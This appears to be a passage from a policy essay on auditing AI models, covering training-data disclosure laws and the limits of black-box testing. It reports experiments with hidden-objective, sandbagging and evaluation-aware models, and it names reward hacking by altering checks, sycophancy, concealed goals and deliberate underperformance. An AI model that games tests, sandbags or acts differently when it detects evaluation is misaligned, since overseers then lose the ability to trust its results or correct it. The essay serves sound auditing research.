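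*Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a page by the advocacy group Center for AI and Digital Policy, argues that removing certain training data is probably the best safeguard against misuse of models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also argues that outsiders can't tell whether a developer has removed the data. A model's refusal to answer a question about a pathogen doesn't show that the data was removed, because the model may still be able to produce the answer.

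Faults in the rewards come from the developer's own choices. If a model earns a reward whenever a program it was asked to repair passes a set of automatic checks, it can earn the reward by repairing the program or by altering the checks, and training strengthens whichever it did. An outsider who later sees the model alter checks cannot tell whether the behaviour is new or was rewarded thousands of times in training. The two cases call for different responses, because repeated reward suggests a habit that may appear in other kinds of work.

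A similar case involving human feedback became public in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Users could see the flattery, but only OpenAI could investigate its cause. It later said it had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers, which had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Such flattery interests both communities because it can harm vulnerable users and is a mild case of a model learning to please its graders.

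### How auditors use the records

Casper and colleagues write that outside-the-box information helps auditors design and run better tests, gives them clues to possible problems, and lets them trace a problem to its source.

Access to a developer's work improves tests partly by saving auditors time. An auditor who fine-tunes a large model to look for dormant abilities needs settings that can take weeks or months to get right. The developer has already done that work and can share its code. Its own test results also show auditors what it has checked, so they can spend their time on what it has not. An auditor can assess a repair better with the examples the developer used for it and the model's weights from before and after.

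Shortcuts taken in training often give auditors clues about a model's flaws. If an unrepresentative group of people graded the model's answers, an auditor who knows this can look for that group's biases instead of guessing which of many possible biases to test for. A test set can also mislead an auditor if it comes from the same lopsided source as the training data, because it will have the same gaps and the model will do well on it.

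Tracing a fault to its source matters because the same fault can have several causes. A model might give worse medical advice to people who write in a certain dialect because the web contains little medical text in that dialect, because the cleaning filter removed it, or because raters marked such answers down. The remedies are, respectively, to collect more data, change the filter, and recruit or instruct raters differently. In an Anthropic experiment, the teams that could search a model's training data were the ones that found an objective researchers had hidden in the model.

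While lobbying the European Union in 2021, Google claimed there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than "direct access to source code", such as testing inputs against outputs. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. It is reasonable for performance, since the quickest way to learn whether the medical advice is worse for some users is to ask for it in different dialects. But asking won't reveal which of the three causes is responsible, and the evidence for two of them is in the data and the cleaning code.

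Records also show what the developer knew and what it decided. Casper and colleagues argue that documents can reveal why a company preferred one design to another and how it responded to bad test results, and that developers who expect such scrutiny may take fewer risks. This use of records is closest to what Pasquale wanted, because it concerns the firm's conduct more than the model's behaviour.

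### What the disclosure rules require

In July 2025 the European Commission issued a template for the training data summary that the EU's AI Act requires. The developer gives the size of its data in broad ranges, names the main public datasets, and states whether it also used licensed, user or synthetic data (data that a model generated). For web pages it collected itself, it lists the domains that supplied the most content, up to the top 10%, with a shorter list for small companies. The summary covers fine-tuning as well as pre-training. To protect trade secrets, the Act aims for a summary that is broad rather than technically detailed.

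California's AB 2013 covers generative AI systems released since January 2022 and offered to Californians, including free ones. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the law's 12 disclosure topics, which include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, any copyrighted or personal information, the dates of collection, the use of synthetic data, and whether and why the developer cleaned the data. Developers can give estimates for datasets that keep changing. The law sets no penalty of its own, and legislative analysts expected the state to enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law.

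OpenAI's California summary groups the data for all its systems into broad sources, such as public material, partnerships, users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and dates the start of collection to around 2018. An illustrator checking whether a company trained on her drawings might get the name of a dataset and a period to check, but California's law does not require a searchable list of works. The European list of domains is more useful to a publisher, which can look for its own website. If the site is missing, the developer may still have used it, because the list covers only the top 10% of domains.

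An auditor would learn little from either document. Neither law requires a developer to disclose how much its data overlaps with tests, what its reward rules were, what it told its raters, or what its internal tests found. A developer can answer California's question about cleaning by saying that it filtered out harmful material, without saying how much got through. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of disclosure to evaluators, and even the lowest includes the topics and websites that the developer excluded and the "dual-use" topics it kept, which have both peaceful and harmful applications. The middle level adds an estimate of how much dual-use data got past the filters. CAIDP is right that outsiders cannot check the removal of weapons data without transparency, but even a summary that complies with AB 2013 may not let them do so.

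The public summaries do require a company to make statements it may later have to defend. If a developer declares that it used no personal information and its model then outputs someone's phone number, the state can pursue the contradiction.

### xAI's challenge to the California law

Even this much disclosure is in dispute. xAI, which makes the Grok models and now goes by SpaceXAI, sued California over AB 2013 on 29 December 2025, days before the law took effect. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports that the company called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and claimed that datasets are valuable because they are not public. xAI argues that the law takes its property without compensation, is too vague, and violates its First Amendment right to free speech by forcing it to speak.

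On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case proceeds. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes him criticising xAI's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals" about the AI industry. This weakness is specific to xAI's evidence, so a developer might do better if it could point to a particular unusual dataset and show that the required summary would expose it.

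xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which heard the case on 18 November 2026. The judges appeared sceptical of xAI and mentioned the court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge to Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. But Judge Danielle Forrest also asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. By 28 November the court had not published a decision. The duty to disclose remains in force, and whatever the appeal judges decide about suspending the law, the constitutional claims themselves are still unresolved.

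The standard of review may matter more than who wins. xAI wants strict scrutiny, under which California would have to show a compelling interest and a rule closely fitted to it. Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech and applied an intermediate test. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a non-profit, prefers the more lenient test that US courts use for factual, uncontroversial statements about products, and compares the summary to an ingredient label. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that a broad ruling under strict scrutiny could threaten nearly any disclosure law, including the safety-reporting laws of California, Illinois and New York. A ruling on trade secrets or vagueness would probably do less damage to other disclosure laws.

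That prospect has brought the two communities into the same case. Privacy groups, child-safety organisations and AI researchers are among California's supporters. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) quotes one brief that lists personal information, "benchmark contamination" and illegal material as things that undisclosed data can conceal.

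### Confidential disclosure to auditors

Developers have real reasons not to publish everything, so the proposed answer is to show auditors in confidence what the public doesn't see. How well this works depends on why a developer is withholding the information.

Google raised data poisoning as a risk of publishing its training data sources. Showing the list to an auditor in confidence adds little to that risk, and the auditor can look for text that attackers have already planted.

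Privacy is a strong reason not to publish training data, which contains personal details and, at some companies, users' conversations. But an auditor may not need a copy. Charnock and colleagues put "controlled querying" of datasets at their highest level of disclosure. This would let an auditor search for phone numbers or test questions while the data stays with the company. Casper and colleagues describe a proposal in which auditors get complete access to a mock dataset and model, write their tests on those, and submit the tests for the company to run on the real data and model.

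Competitive concerns are harder to address. In its appeal, xAI argued that even a partial account of its sources could tip off rivals about what to collect, and the recreation of GPT-2's dataset from a short description suggests that this concern is reasonable. A confidentiality agreement stops an auditor from publishing, but Charnock and colleagues share the companies' worry that evaluators could carry know-how to a rival, even unintentionally. They suggest accounts that expire, logs of every file an auditor opens, and access only to what each task requires. Casper and colleagues reply that employees may be the greater risk, because developers regularly recruit one another's researchers. A company that accepts that risk can probably accept a few auditors under stricter terms.

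Confidentiality helps least with legal exposure. If an auditor finds pirated books or abuse images in a dataset, the company learns something it may have preferred not to know, and a court might later demand the auditor's report. Casper and colleagues suggest that developers may limit access partly because they fear reputational harm and liability. Better security does not remove that fear, so voluntary arrangements will probably give auditors the least access to a company's most embarrassing records.

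Even under a confidential arrangement, an outside evaluator may learn little about a developer's internal test results. OpenAI once attested to METR that its internal results did not contradict METR's findings. That is better than nothing, but METR had to take OpenAI's word for it. Charnock and colleagues would go as far as having developers share full reports and transcripts, with hazardous details removed. They note that some developers report only how a model performs with its safeguards on, which makes it look less dangerous than it would be if someone got around them.

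Confidential disclosure also leaves out the people whose data is at issue. An auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement who found the illustrator's drawings could tell the company, and perhaps a regulator, but not her. To find out, she would still need a public record much more detailed than either law now requires.

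## Why querying a model is not enough to audit it

An auditor with none of these records can still question the model and read its answers. In January 2024, as far as the public knew, outside audits of the leading closed models consisted mostly of such querying. That month, Casper and colleagues released a preprint arguing that this was not enough. The paper, which has 21 authors, three of them from Apollo Research, appeared that June at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. Casper and colleagues accept that queries are useful but object to basing a rigorous audit on queries alone, which they compare to judging software without reading or modifying its source code.

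### Five limits of black-box testing

A language model accepts far more inputs than anyone could try. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁹⁴ prompts of 20 words, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Auditors therefore pick the inputs that seem relevant, which means guessing in advance where the faults are. Most of the possible prompts are nonsense, but auditors can't safely ignore them, because some of the strings that get a model past its refusals look like gibberish that no human tester would think of typing. Casper and colleagues note that black-box methods have been unreliable at finding such "jailbreaks" and backdoors.

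Querying also tests the whole product at once. If a chatbot refuses a question about growing a pathogen, the auditor can't tell whether the model declined or one of the filters around it stopped the request. Anyone estimating what would happen if the weights leaked needs to know which it was, because a thief would get the model without the filters.

The results of querying a model can mislead because they depend on which questions the auditor wrote. A hiring tool might mark women down for engineering jobs and up for nursing jobs, so that the total scores for men and women balance on one set of test applications but not on another with a different mix of jobs. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to those questions while leaving the bias in place.

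Casper and colleagues also cite work by Rylan Schaeffer and others on abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models grow. Suppose a task has a ten-digit answer that counts as correct only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right 50% of the time scores 0.1%, one at 80% scores 11%, and one at 95% scores 60%, so steady improvement looks like a sudden jump. This only weakly supports Casper and colleagues' conclusion, because the problem is in the scoring, which an auditor could fix without access to the model's weights.

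An auditor limited to queries may explain a model's decisions wrongly, because they can only change an input and watch whether the output changes. Suppose a lender's model rejects an applicant who earns £28,000 but accepts the same applicant at £32,000. The auditor might conclude that the income was too low when the model actually uses the ratio of debt to income. Telling the applicant to earn more would then be poor advice, because paying off a credit card would have worked as well. According to Casper and colleagues, such methods often fail to identify what caused a decision, and a dishonest owner can exploit them to give a harmful decision an innocent explanation.

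Querying also doesn't show what causes the failures it finds. The main remedy is then to train the model on the examples that went wrong, which may correct those examples without fixing the cause. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety training. This limit matters less than the others if the auditor only has to find faults, since the developer has the weights and can do the diagnosis itself. It matters more when the auditor has to judge whether the developer's repair worked.

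### What a clean run of tests proves

Even an auditor who chose inputs perfectly would be left with some uncertainty, and the size of it is easy to work out. Let p be the share of all uses in which the model fails badly, and suppose the auditor draws n queries at random from those uses. Each query passes with probability 1 − p, so all of them pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If the auditor sees no failures, the question is how large p could be before a clean run became implausible. Taking a 5% chance as the threshold gives

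(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

| Clean queries | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures this allows in 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 300 |
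| 300 million | 0.000001% | 1 |

The figures are upper limits, and the true rate may well be zero. Whether a limit is low enough depends on how much harm each failure could do. In 100 million answers, 30,000 wrong dates would be a good record, but 30,000 sets of usable attack instructions would be a disaster.

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, derives the same relation from the other direction, showing that an auditor needs about 3/ε queries to have a 95% chance of meeting a failure that occurs at rate ε. Good auditors find faults with fewer queries because they look where they expect trouble instead of sampling at random. But the rule of three does not apply to a targeted search, so when one finds nothing, the auditor cannot infer a failure rate from it.

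### When the tests differ from real use

Outside auditors can rarely draw a random sample of real use, because the developer holds the record of what people ask. Srivastava gives two examples of what goes wrong. A company tests a self-driving car on data with very little snow, then sells it to someone who lives where it snows all winter. A developer tests a language model on mostly polite prompts, but some customers send almost only abusive ones.

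Suppose a model always fails under a condition that arises in 1 of every 100,000 test queries but in 1 of every 100 real uses. An auditor who runs 10,000 queries has about a 90% chance of never triggering it. If the auditor sees no failures, the rule of three would put the upper bound at 30,000 failures in 100 million uses, when the true number is a million.

Analyzing the same answers more carefully doesn't solve this problem. Srivastava's proof compares two models that behave identically except under the rare condition, where one is safe and the other fails. An auditor whose queries miss the condition sees the same answers from both, so any failure rate the auditor reports must be wrong for at least one of them. With the numbers above, his formula gives an average error of at least 0.23 percentage points, or more than 220,000 failures in 100 million uses. Adapting each question to the previous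 answers doesn't help if the condition has no pattern to follow. Someone could even build a trigger using the same mathematics as encryption, which would make finding it by testing about as hard as breaking a cipher.

These are worst-case results from a preprint by one author. They show that such models can exist, but give little evidence of how common they are. Ordinary faults tend to cause problems in similar conditions too (a car that fails in snow probably also does badly in sleet), so a careful tester can track them down. A fault is harder to find when something keeps the condition that triggers it out of tests, as can happen when the model recognises that it is being tested.

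### Models that recognise a test

If a model behaves well only when it thinks it is being evaluated, more queries of the same kind don't help, because each one is an evaluation. The early evidence that models can recognise tests was anecdotal. In 2024, when Anthropic was testing whether Claude 3 Opus could find a sentence in a long document, the model speculated that someone had put the sentence there as a joke or to see whether it was paying attention. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could recognise tests of its alignment (whether it pursues the aims its developer intended) and often worked out their precise purpose. Apollo Research found that it reasoned about being tested in up to a third of runs in some tests. Anthropic reports that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 made such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during training.

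Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured the ability more systematically in *EvalDetectBench*, a project with researchers at the UK AI Security Institute. They collected 413 transcripts of evaluations and 333 of real use, and asked 12 models to say which were which, using up to five questions chosen to suit each model. A model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen evaluation as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model did best in each of the three closed families, which are from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

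The researchers asked the models directly, so they treat these scores as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted. They also assumed that the models answered honestly, which nobody has tested. The scores partly reflect style, since every model judged conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 to be the most like real use, whoever the user was. A model that can tell a test from real use might not behave differently in the two.

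There is also some evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers found the activation pattern associated with this recognition, strengthened or suppressed it, and saw safety-relevant behaviour change. A model that recognises a test may behave well because it is being watched, act recklessly because a simulation has no real consequences, or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. Test results could therefore make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is.

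Auditors may not be able to tell from a model's answers that it recognizes a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied this in six open-weight models in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*. They used 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt told the model it was talking to a real user and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. From the average difference in activations between the two, they built a probe, a simple instrument for reading a concept off the activations. At the best layer of every model, the probe separated test prompts from ordinary ones with a score above 0.7 on the scale that Li and colleagues used. Yet when another model graded 3,000 answers from each model, at least 93.9% showed no sign that the model thought it was being tested.

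So a model's not mentioning a test in its output is poor evidence that it hasn't detected one. It is less clear from the study what the probe detects, because the real conversations and the test questions also differ in style, and for four of the six models a prompt's probe score was no better than a random direction at predicting what the model wrote about.

Heidari and colleagues report, citing a 2026 Anthropic document, that an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable. An evaluator who saw only answers, without such remarks, would have had less reason to decline.

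More realistic tests are a partial remedy. OpenAI researchers have proposed taking real conversations, removing the last reply and having the new model write its own. Li and colleagues found that the original model's style still showed through even after they replaced the last nine messages. They also concede that the real conversations they used came from public sources and probably don't match any provider's traffic. The best material for a realistic test is the developer's own logs, so even a better black-box test requires data from inside the company.

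### What access to the internals adds

Training uses gradients to work out how to change a model's weights to reduce its error. An auditor with white-box access can keep the weights fixed and use gradients to work out how to change the input to make a harmful output more likely. For an image classifier, one such computation covers every pixel. Without gradients, an auditor would have to change one number slightly at a time, and a small 224-by-224-pixel colour image contains about 150,000 numbers. Text is harder to attack this way because words can't be changed by small amounts, but researchers have workable approximations.

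Attackers already use such methods indirectly. According to Casper and colleagues, people found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by computing them on an open model and then trying them on the closed one. An auditor can do the same with only query access. This narrows the gap between query-only audits and those with deeper access, but not reliably, since an attack computed on one model may fail on another that has the same weakness. Human testers remain useful alongside the algorithms because they find failures in ordinary language that the algorithms tend to miss.

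An auditor can also disturb a model's activations directly, without looking for an input that would do so. If the model keeps refusing under every disturbance up to a certain size, the result covers many inputs that nobody has thought of, possibly including a hidden trigger. This method can raise false alarms, because a disturbance that stops the model from refusing may not correspond to any text that someone could write.

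Studying a model's internal representations can, in principle, give evidence that a fault is absent, which queries can't do. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its user. Using only queries, an auditor could collect answers and look for signs that the model tells conservatives and liberals what they want to hear. An auditor with access to the model's activations could train a classifier to predict from them whether the user had mentioned being conservative or liberal. If the classifier failed, the model would have nothing to pander to, which would be stronger evidence than any number of even-handed answers.

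The reassuring result in this example is unlikely. A competent language model will almost certainly register that a user has just called herself a conservative, because it needs to follow the conversation, so the classifier will succeed whether or not the model panders. To test for pandering, the auditor would have to alter that internal signal and see whether the model's opinions change. A failed classifier is not conclusive either, because the information may be there in a form too complicated for it to find. Casper and colleagues admit that these methods are imperfect and that nobody has thoroughly analyzed a large model's workings. They hope eventually to understand models well enough to predict how they will act across broad classes of input.

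Training a model to refuse often leaves the harmful ability in place. An auditor who fine-tunes the model on a few examples can find out what it would do for someone who stole the weights, or for an ordinary customer if the developer sells fine-tuning as a service. This is probably the most useful test for a regulator deciding how well a company must guard its weights, and queries can't replace it.

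In its summary of the paper, Apollo Research argues that knowing why a model behaves well is worth more than seeing it behave well. Stress tests and fine-tuning don't show why, because they only make the search for bad behaviour more rigorous. Only interpretability could, and it is the least mature of the three methods. Several experiments have since measured how much auditors gain from better access.

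### The case for black-box audits

In 2021, Google claimed to EU lawmakers that testing inputs against outputs would always be better than access to source code. This is easier to defend for a neural network than for ordinary software, because the code that trains and runs a language model contains almost nothing of what the model has learned. But for the same reason, the claim is not an argument against giving auditors access to weights and activations, which do contain what the model has learned.

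Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, make a better case for black-box access. They point out that the same training data, training procedure or architecture can produce many different models, depending on the settings and on chance, so only the finished model is evidence about the system people will use. They would therefore guarantee every auditor at least black-box access, which exposes few trade secrets, lets the auditor try situations that haven't arisen yet, and allows one standard test to be used on many different models. They compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to inspecting every component.

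Cen and Alur also argue that AI suits this kind of audit better than people do. Recruiters being audited for discrimination may behave better than usual while the auditor is there, but Cen and Alur think an AI system's answers are guaranteed to be faithful to how it would behave in practice. This was reasonable for the hiring software they had in mind, which cannot recognize an audit. It no longer holds for frontier language models, which, like the recruiters, may behave better when they are being audited.

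In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its diesel cars contained software that detected laboratory emissions tests and reduced emissions while they ran. Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road, without the source code. Their work supports black-box testing under realistic conditions, but regulators still needed the company's admission to learn that the discrepancy was deliberate.

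Auditors can find many harms from a model's outputs alone. ProPublica measured unequal error rates in the COMPAS risk scores without access to the formula. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial systems that guess a person's sex from a photograph, and found error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. This disparity was unacceptable, and showing it did not require the weights. A single confirmed output can prove that a failure exists, and a well-designed sample can show that one group fares worse than another. For such questions, black-box access may be all an auditor needs, and refusing it would be much harder to justify than refusing the weights.

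White-box methods also have limits. When Heidari and colleagues pushed four models' activations along the direction their probe had found, one model returned empty answers at some strengths. Srivastava calculates that if a probe were right 90% of the time, both when the dangerous condition was present and when it was absent, about 62,000 inputs would suffice to estimate a model's failure rate to within five percentage points. Those inputs would have to come from real use, and getting within one point would take 25 times as many.

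Cen and Alur concede that a black-box audit can't show what developers intended or whether they followed good practice. One of their examples is Facebook's ranking formula, which around 2017 gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a "like". The company's own data scientists found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, and the public learned of it only from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who had seen the formula could have asked about it years earlier. Cen and Alur still think full access is often unnecessary, because an audit tailored to each system's details could not be repeated across an industry.

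The disagreement with Casper and colleagues is therefore fairly small, and much of it is about who has the burden of proof. Cen and Alur compare an audit to a statistical test, which keeps one hypothesis until the evidence overturns it, just as a court presumes innocence. If the law presumes a model safe, an auditor has to find a failure, and queries can do that. If the law presumes it unsafe, the developer has to prove its safety. To show that the model fails less than once in a million uses, the developer would need 3 million queries without a failure, by the rule of three. Those queries would have to resemble real use, and the model must not recognise that it is being tested. Presuming a model unsafe is easier to defend for the most severe harms, but those are also the harms for which queries are least able to prove safety.

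Casper and colleagues fear that a weak audit can do more harm than none, because it lends a company credibility it hasn't earned, and that regulators may adopt black-box testing as the standard because it came first. They don't claim that deeper access would be enough, since the interests of auditors and developers can compromise even an audit with full access. They want every audit report to state what access the auditors had and what methods they used. A report that a model passed 10,000 tests would then have to state who chose the questions and whether the filters were on. It should also state whether the model showed any sign of noticing that it was being tested.

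## Experiments that compare auditors with more and less access

Nobody can score an audit of ChatGPT or Claude, because nobody has a complete list of the faults the auditors should have found. To learn how much access helps, researchers therefore build models with faults they have chosen and ask other people or AI systems to find them, in what they call an auditing game. They can then give groups of auditors different kinds of access and count how often each group finds the faults.

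### The hidden-objective game

In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published a game that several other groups have since built on. They trained a language model to pursue an objective and to conceal it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means earning rewards by cheating, for example by altering a program's checks. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three of them found the objective, according to Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) in *AuditBench*. The successful teams had the model's weights and its training data. The team that failed could use the model only through an API, as Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*

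This result is limited evidence that access helps, because only one team worked through the API. If access made no difference and one team was going to fail for some other reason, such as having less experienced members, there would still be a one in four chance that it was the API team.

The game also can't show which part of the access mattered, since the successful teams had both weights and data. A team might have found the objective by only searching the data or only studying the model's activations. This matters because a developer could let auditors search its training data without exposing the weights. To test each kind of access separately, the organisers would have needed some teams with only the weights and others with only the data, preferably several of each. That takes a lot of qualified people, and as Sheshadri and colleagues observe, nobody can play the same game again after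 learning the answer.

AI systems can play auditing games as often as the organisers like. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (July 2025) describes three AI agents that do auditing work. One holds hundreds of probing conversations with a model in parallel, and Anthropic reports that it found 7 of 10 behaviours that researchers had planted in test models. Most later comparisons of access also use an AI system as the auditor.

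### Prompting compared with looking inside

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One kind answered every question as though the user were a woman (or, in another version, a man), another followed an encoded instruction in its prompt, and the third gave hints about a secret word. A smaller language model acted as the auditor. The researchers told it what sort of secret to look for, and it had to guess the secret from a single exchange.

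The most effective method was prefilling, in which the auditor writes the first few words of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and the model continues. In a related method, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own. Marks and colleagues had introduced this method on the theory that a chat model learns secrecy mainly for its own side of a conversation. With these two methods, the auditor succeeded more than 90% of the time on the user's sex and the encoded instruction, but no method did well on the secret word when the auditor asked about it directly.

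The white-box methods searched the model's middle layers for words or concepts that it represented but left out of its answers. They helped the auditor, but less than prefilling did. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, which leaves little to find in the activations. When the researchers asked ordinary questions that made the model draw on the secret, the same methods improved the auditor's guesses considerably in most settings.

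Sheshadri and colleagues ran a larger comparison using 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, inventing citations on AI safety, or giving only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, ending each run with 10 guesses about its hidden behaviour. The researchers counted a run as a success if any guess was right, which is more generous than a regulator would be.

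The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. Adding black-box methods such as prefilling made almost no difference at first, because the agent used them badly. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, where a model continues raw text, the agent never tried it. The researchers then added a helper model that wrote many varied prompts for each method and collected the results. The success rate rose to 58.0% with text completion, 53.2% with writing the user's side of the conversation, and 51.6% with prefilling.

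None of the five white-box tools did as well as these three. Some reported the concepts they found in the model's activations, and others shifted the activations in a chosen direction to make the model more candid. On the easiest group of models, the white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models with the strongest training against confession, the agent's success rate was three or four percentage points lower with these tools than with chat alone. Shifting a model toward honesty lowered the overall rate the most, to 22.3%, because the model then often reported faults it didn't have and the agent investigated them.

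Part of the problem was that the agent could not use good evidence. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing answers that worked only on the known tests. A white-box tool correctly reported concepts related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap between what a tool reveals and what an agent does with it may narrow as agents improve.

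These results do not show that a chat window is enough for an auditor. Both groups of researchers count prefilling and raw text completion as black-box methods because the auditor only supplies and reads text. Cywiński and colleagues acknowledge that some of this goes beyond standard API access, and a chat page offers neither method. A developer could truthfully claim to have given an evaluator black-box access while withholding the tools that worked best in both studies.

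"White-box" access is narrower here than in Casper and colleagues' argument. The auditors could read and alter activations but could not fine-tune the model or search its training data. The experiments therefore compare good prompting with only the part of white-box access that depends on interpretability.

It is unclear whether the artificial test models favour white-box or black-box methods. Training a model on one narrow behaviour can leave obvious marks in its activations, which makes white-box methods look better than they are. Cywiński and colleagues found this problem in an early draft of their work and corrected it by mixing in ten times as much unrelated chat. White-box methods still came second. But much of the black-box advantage in AuditBench came from models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. Text completion, which prompts the model to continue a document,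 succeeded in up to 86.6% of runs on those models. On the hardest group, no tool of either kind beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points. A frontier model that concealed something might resemble that group more than the others, but Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which group is the best guide.

Anthropic staff co-wrote both studies, and a developer has some interest in the conclusion that outside auditors don't need access to its models' internals. But the researchers released their models and code, so anyone can rerun the comparison.

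### Finding a model that underperforms on purpose

Prompting did much worse in a game about sandbagging, which is when a model conceals what it can do. Developers and governments use tests of dangerous abilities to decide how many safeguards a model needs, so a model could avoid safeguards by deliberately scoring badly. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, one team prepared five models and a second team judged them. Two of the models underperformed on at least one test, and three were honest.

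In the first phase the second team had 160 person-hours. It had the models' weights and could read their activations, but it could not train the models or use gradients. It judged one of the five models correctly, fewer than random guessing would on average. It suspected all three honest models and was confident about releasing only Cedar, which was underperforming across a wide range of tests. One of the honest models was essentially the same small model that the organisers had given the team as a trustworthy reference. Its ordinary mistakes looked deliberate to the team, which expected a more capable model.

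The team relied mostly on reading transcripts and trying different prompts to see whether scores rose. Neither method distinguished the underperforming models from the honest ones, because some honest models improved more with prompting than Cedar did. The models' activations gave better evidence. A deception probe trained on honest and dishonest statements gave Cedar clearly raised scores on many tests. But harmless habits in other models also triggered the probes, and the team had no good way to identify false alarms, so it gave the probes little weight. The probe didn't work on Oak, the other underperforming model.

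In the second phase, the team had 80 more hours and permission to fine-tune. For each test, it could train a model on a single correct solution, written by a stronger model, and see how far the score rose. A model that is holding back an ability should improve a great deal from one example, more than a model that lacks the ability. The team's confidence that Cedar was underperforming rose from 25% to 96%, and it stopped suspecting one of the honest models. But it also dropped its correct suspicion of Oak, so it finished with two right out of five.

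That is still a poor result, but fine-tuning did better than the final score suggests. It recovered the full ability of both underperforming models. Oak held back only on a set of hacking exercises, which the team ran out of time to train on. When the researchers did so afterwards, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points, which they think would have exposed that it was holding back. Training Oak on a different kind of task or training it to stop refusing requests would not have been enough.

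Fine-tuning is better at removing deliberate underperformance than at proving it. Honest models sometimes improved too, one of them by 10 points on difficult science questions, and the team kept accusing that model of underperforming on purpose. A regulator who wants to know how dangerous a model could be can train it on an example and use the higher score, whatever caused the improvement. But a regulator who wants to know whether the model or its developer was hiding something needs to know why the score rose, and fine-tuning doesn't reliably show that.

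Taylor and colleagues made only ten models, including five for a practice round, and tested one team of auditors, so they give no error rates. The phases don't isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because the same people had already spent 160 hours on the same models. The organisers had also trained the two models to hold back. A model that underperformed deliberately without being trained to might be harder to catch, or easier if it wrote out its reasoning about the plan.

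Even in this generous setting, the team had only 240 person-hours, about two weeks' work for three people, and left a decisive test undone. Charnock and colleagues, who treat time as part of access, report that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Varying access, queries and computing power together

Each of these experiments gives auditors more of one resource, but other things change too. Goyal and colleagues tried to measure what each resource contributes. Sarah Cen, one of Goyal's co-authors, also co-wrote the defence of black-box audits that compares them to crash tests.

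The experiments varied the auditor's access, data and computing power. At the lowest level of access, the auditor sees only the model's answer. The next level adds the raw score or word probabilities behind that answer. Further levels add the activations of the hidden layers, one layer at a time, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back toward the input. Data is the number of queries the auditor can make, and computing power is measured by the size of the auditor's own tool.

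That tool is a probe, here a small neural network that takes whatever the auditor can see and produces a verdict. The researchers trained it on cases where they knew the right verdict and tested it on new ones. They repeated this 64 times for every combination of the three resources, with different random starting points. Then they drew contour lines through the combinations that performed equally well. If a line connects a point with much access and little data to one with little access and much data, an auditor can substitute one resource for the other. The contour maps use the best of the 64 runs on the test cases, which somewhat overstates the performance of every combination.

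They measured performance on two of their three tasks by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the scale Li and colleagues used for test recognition. Guessing scores 0.5 on this scale and a perfect detector scores 1.

| Question for the auditor | More access | More queries | Larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|
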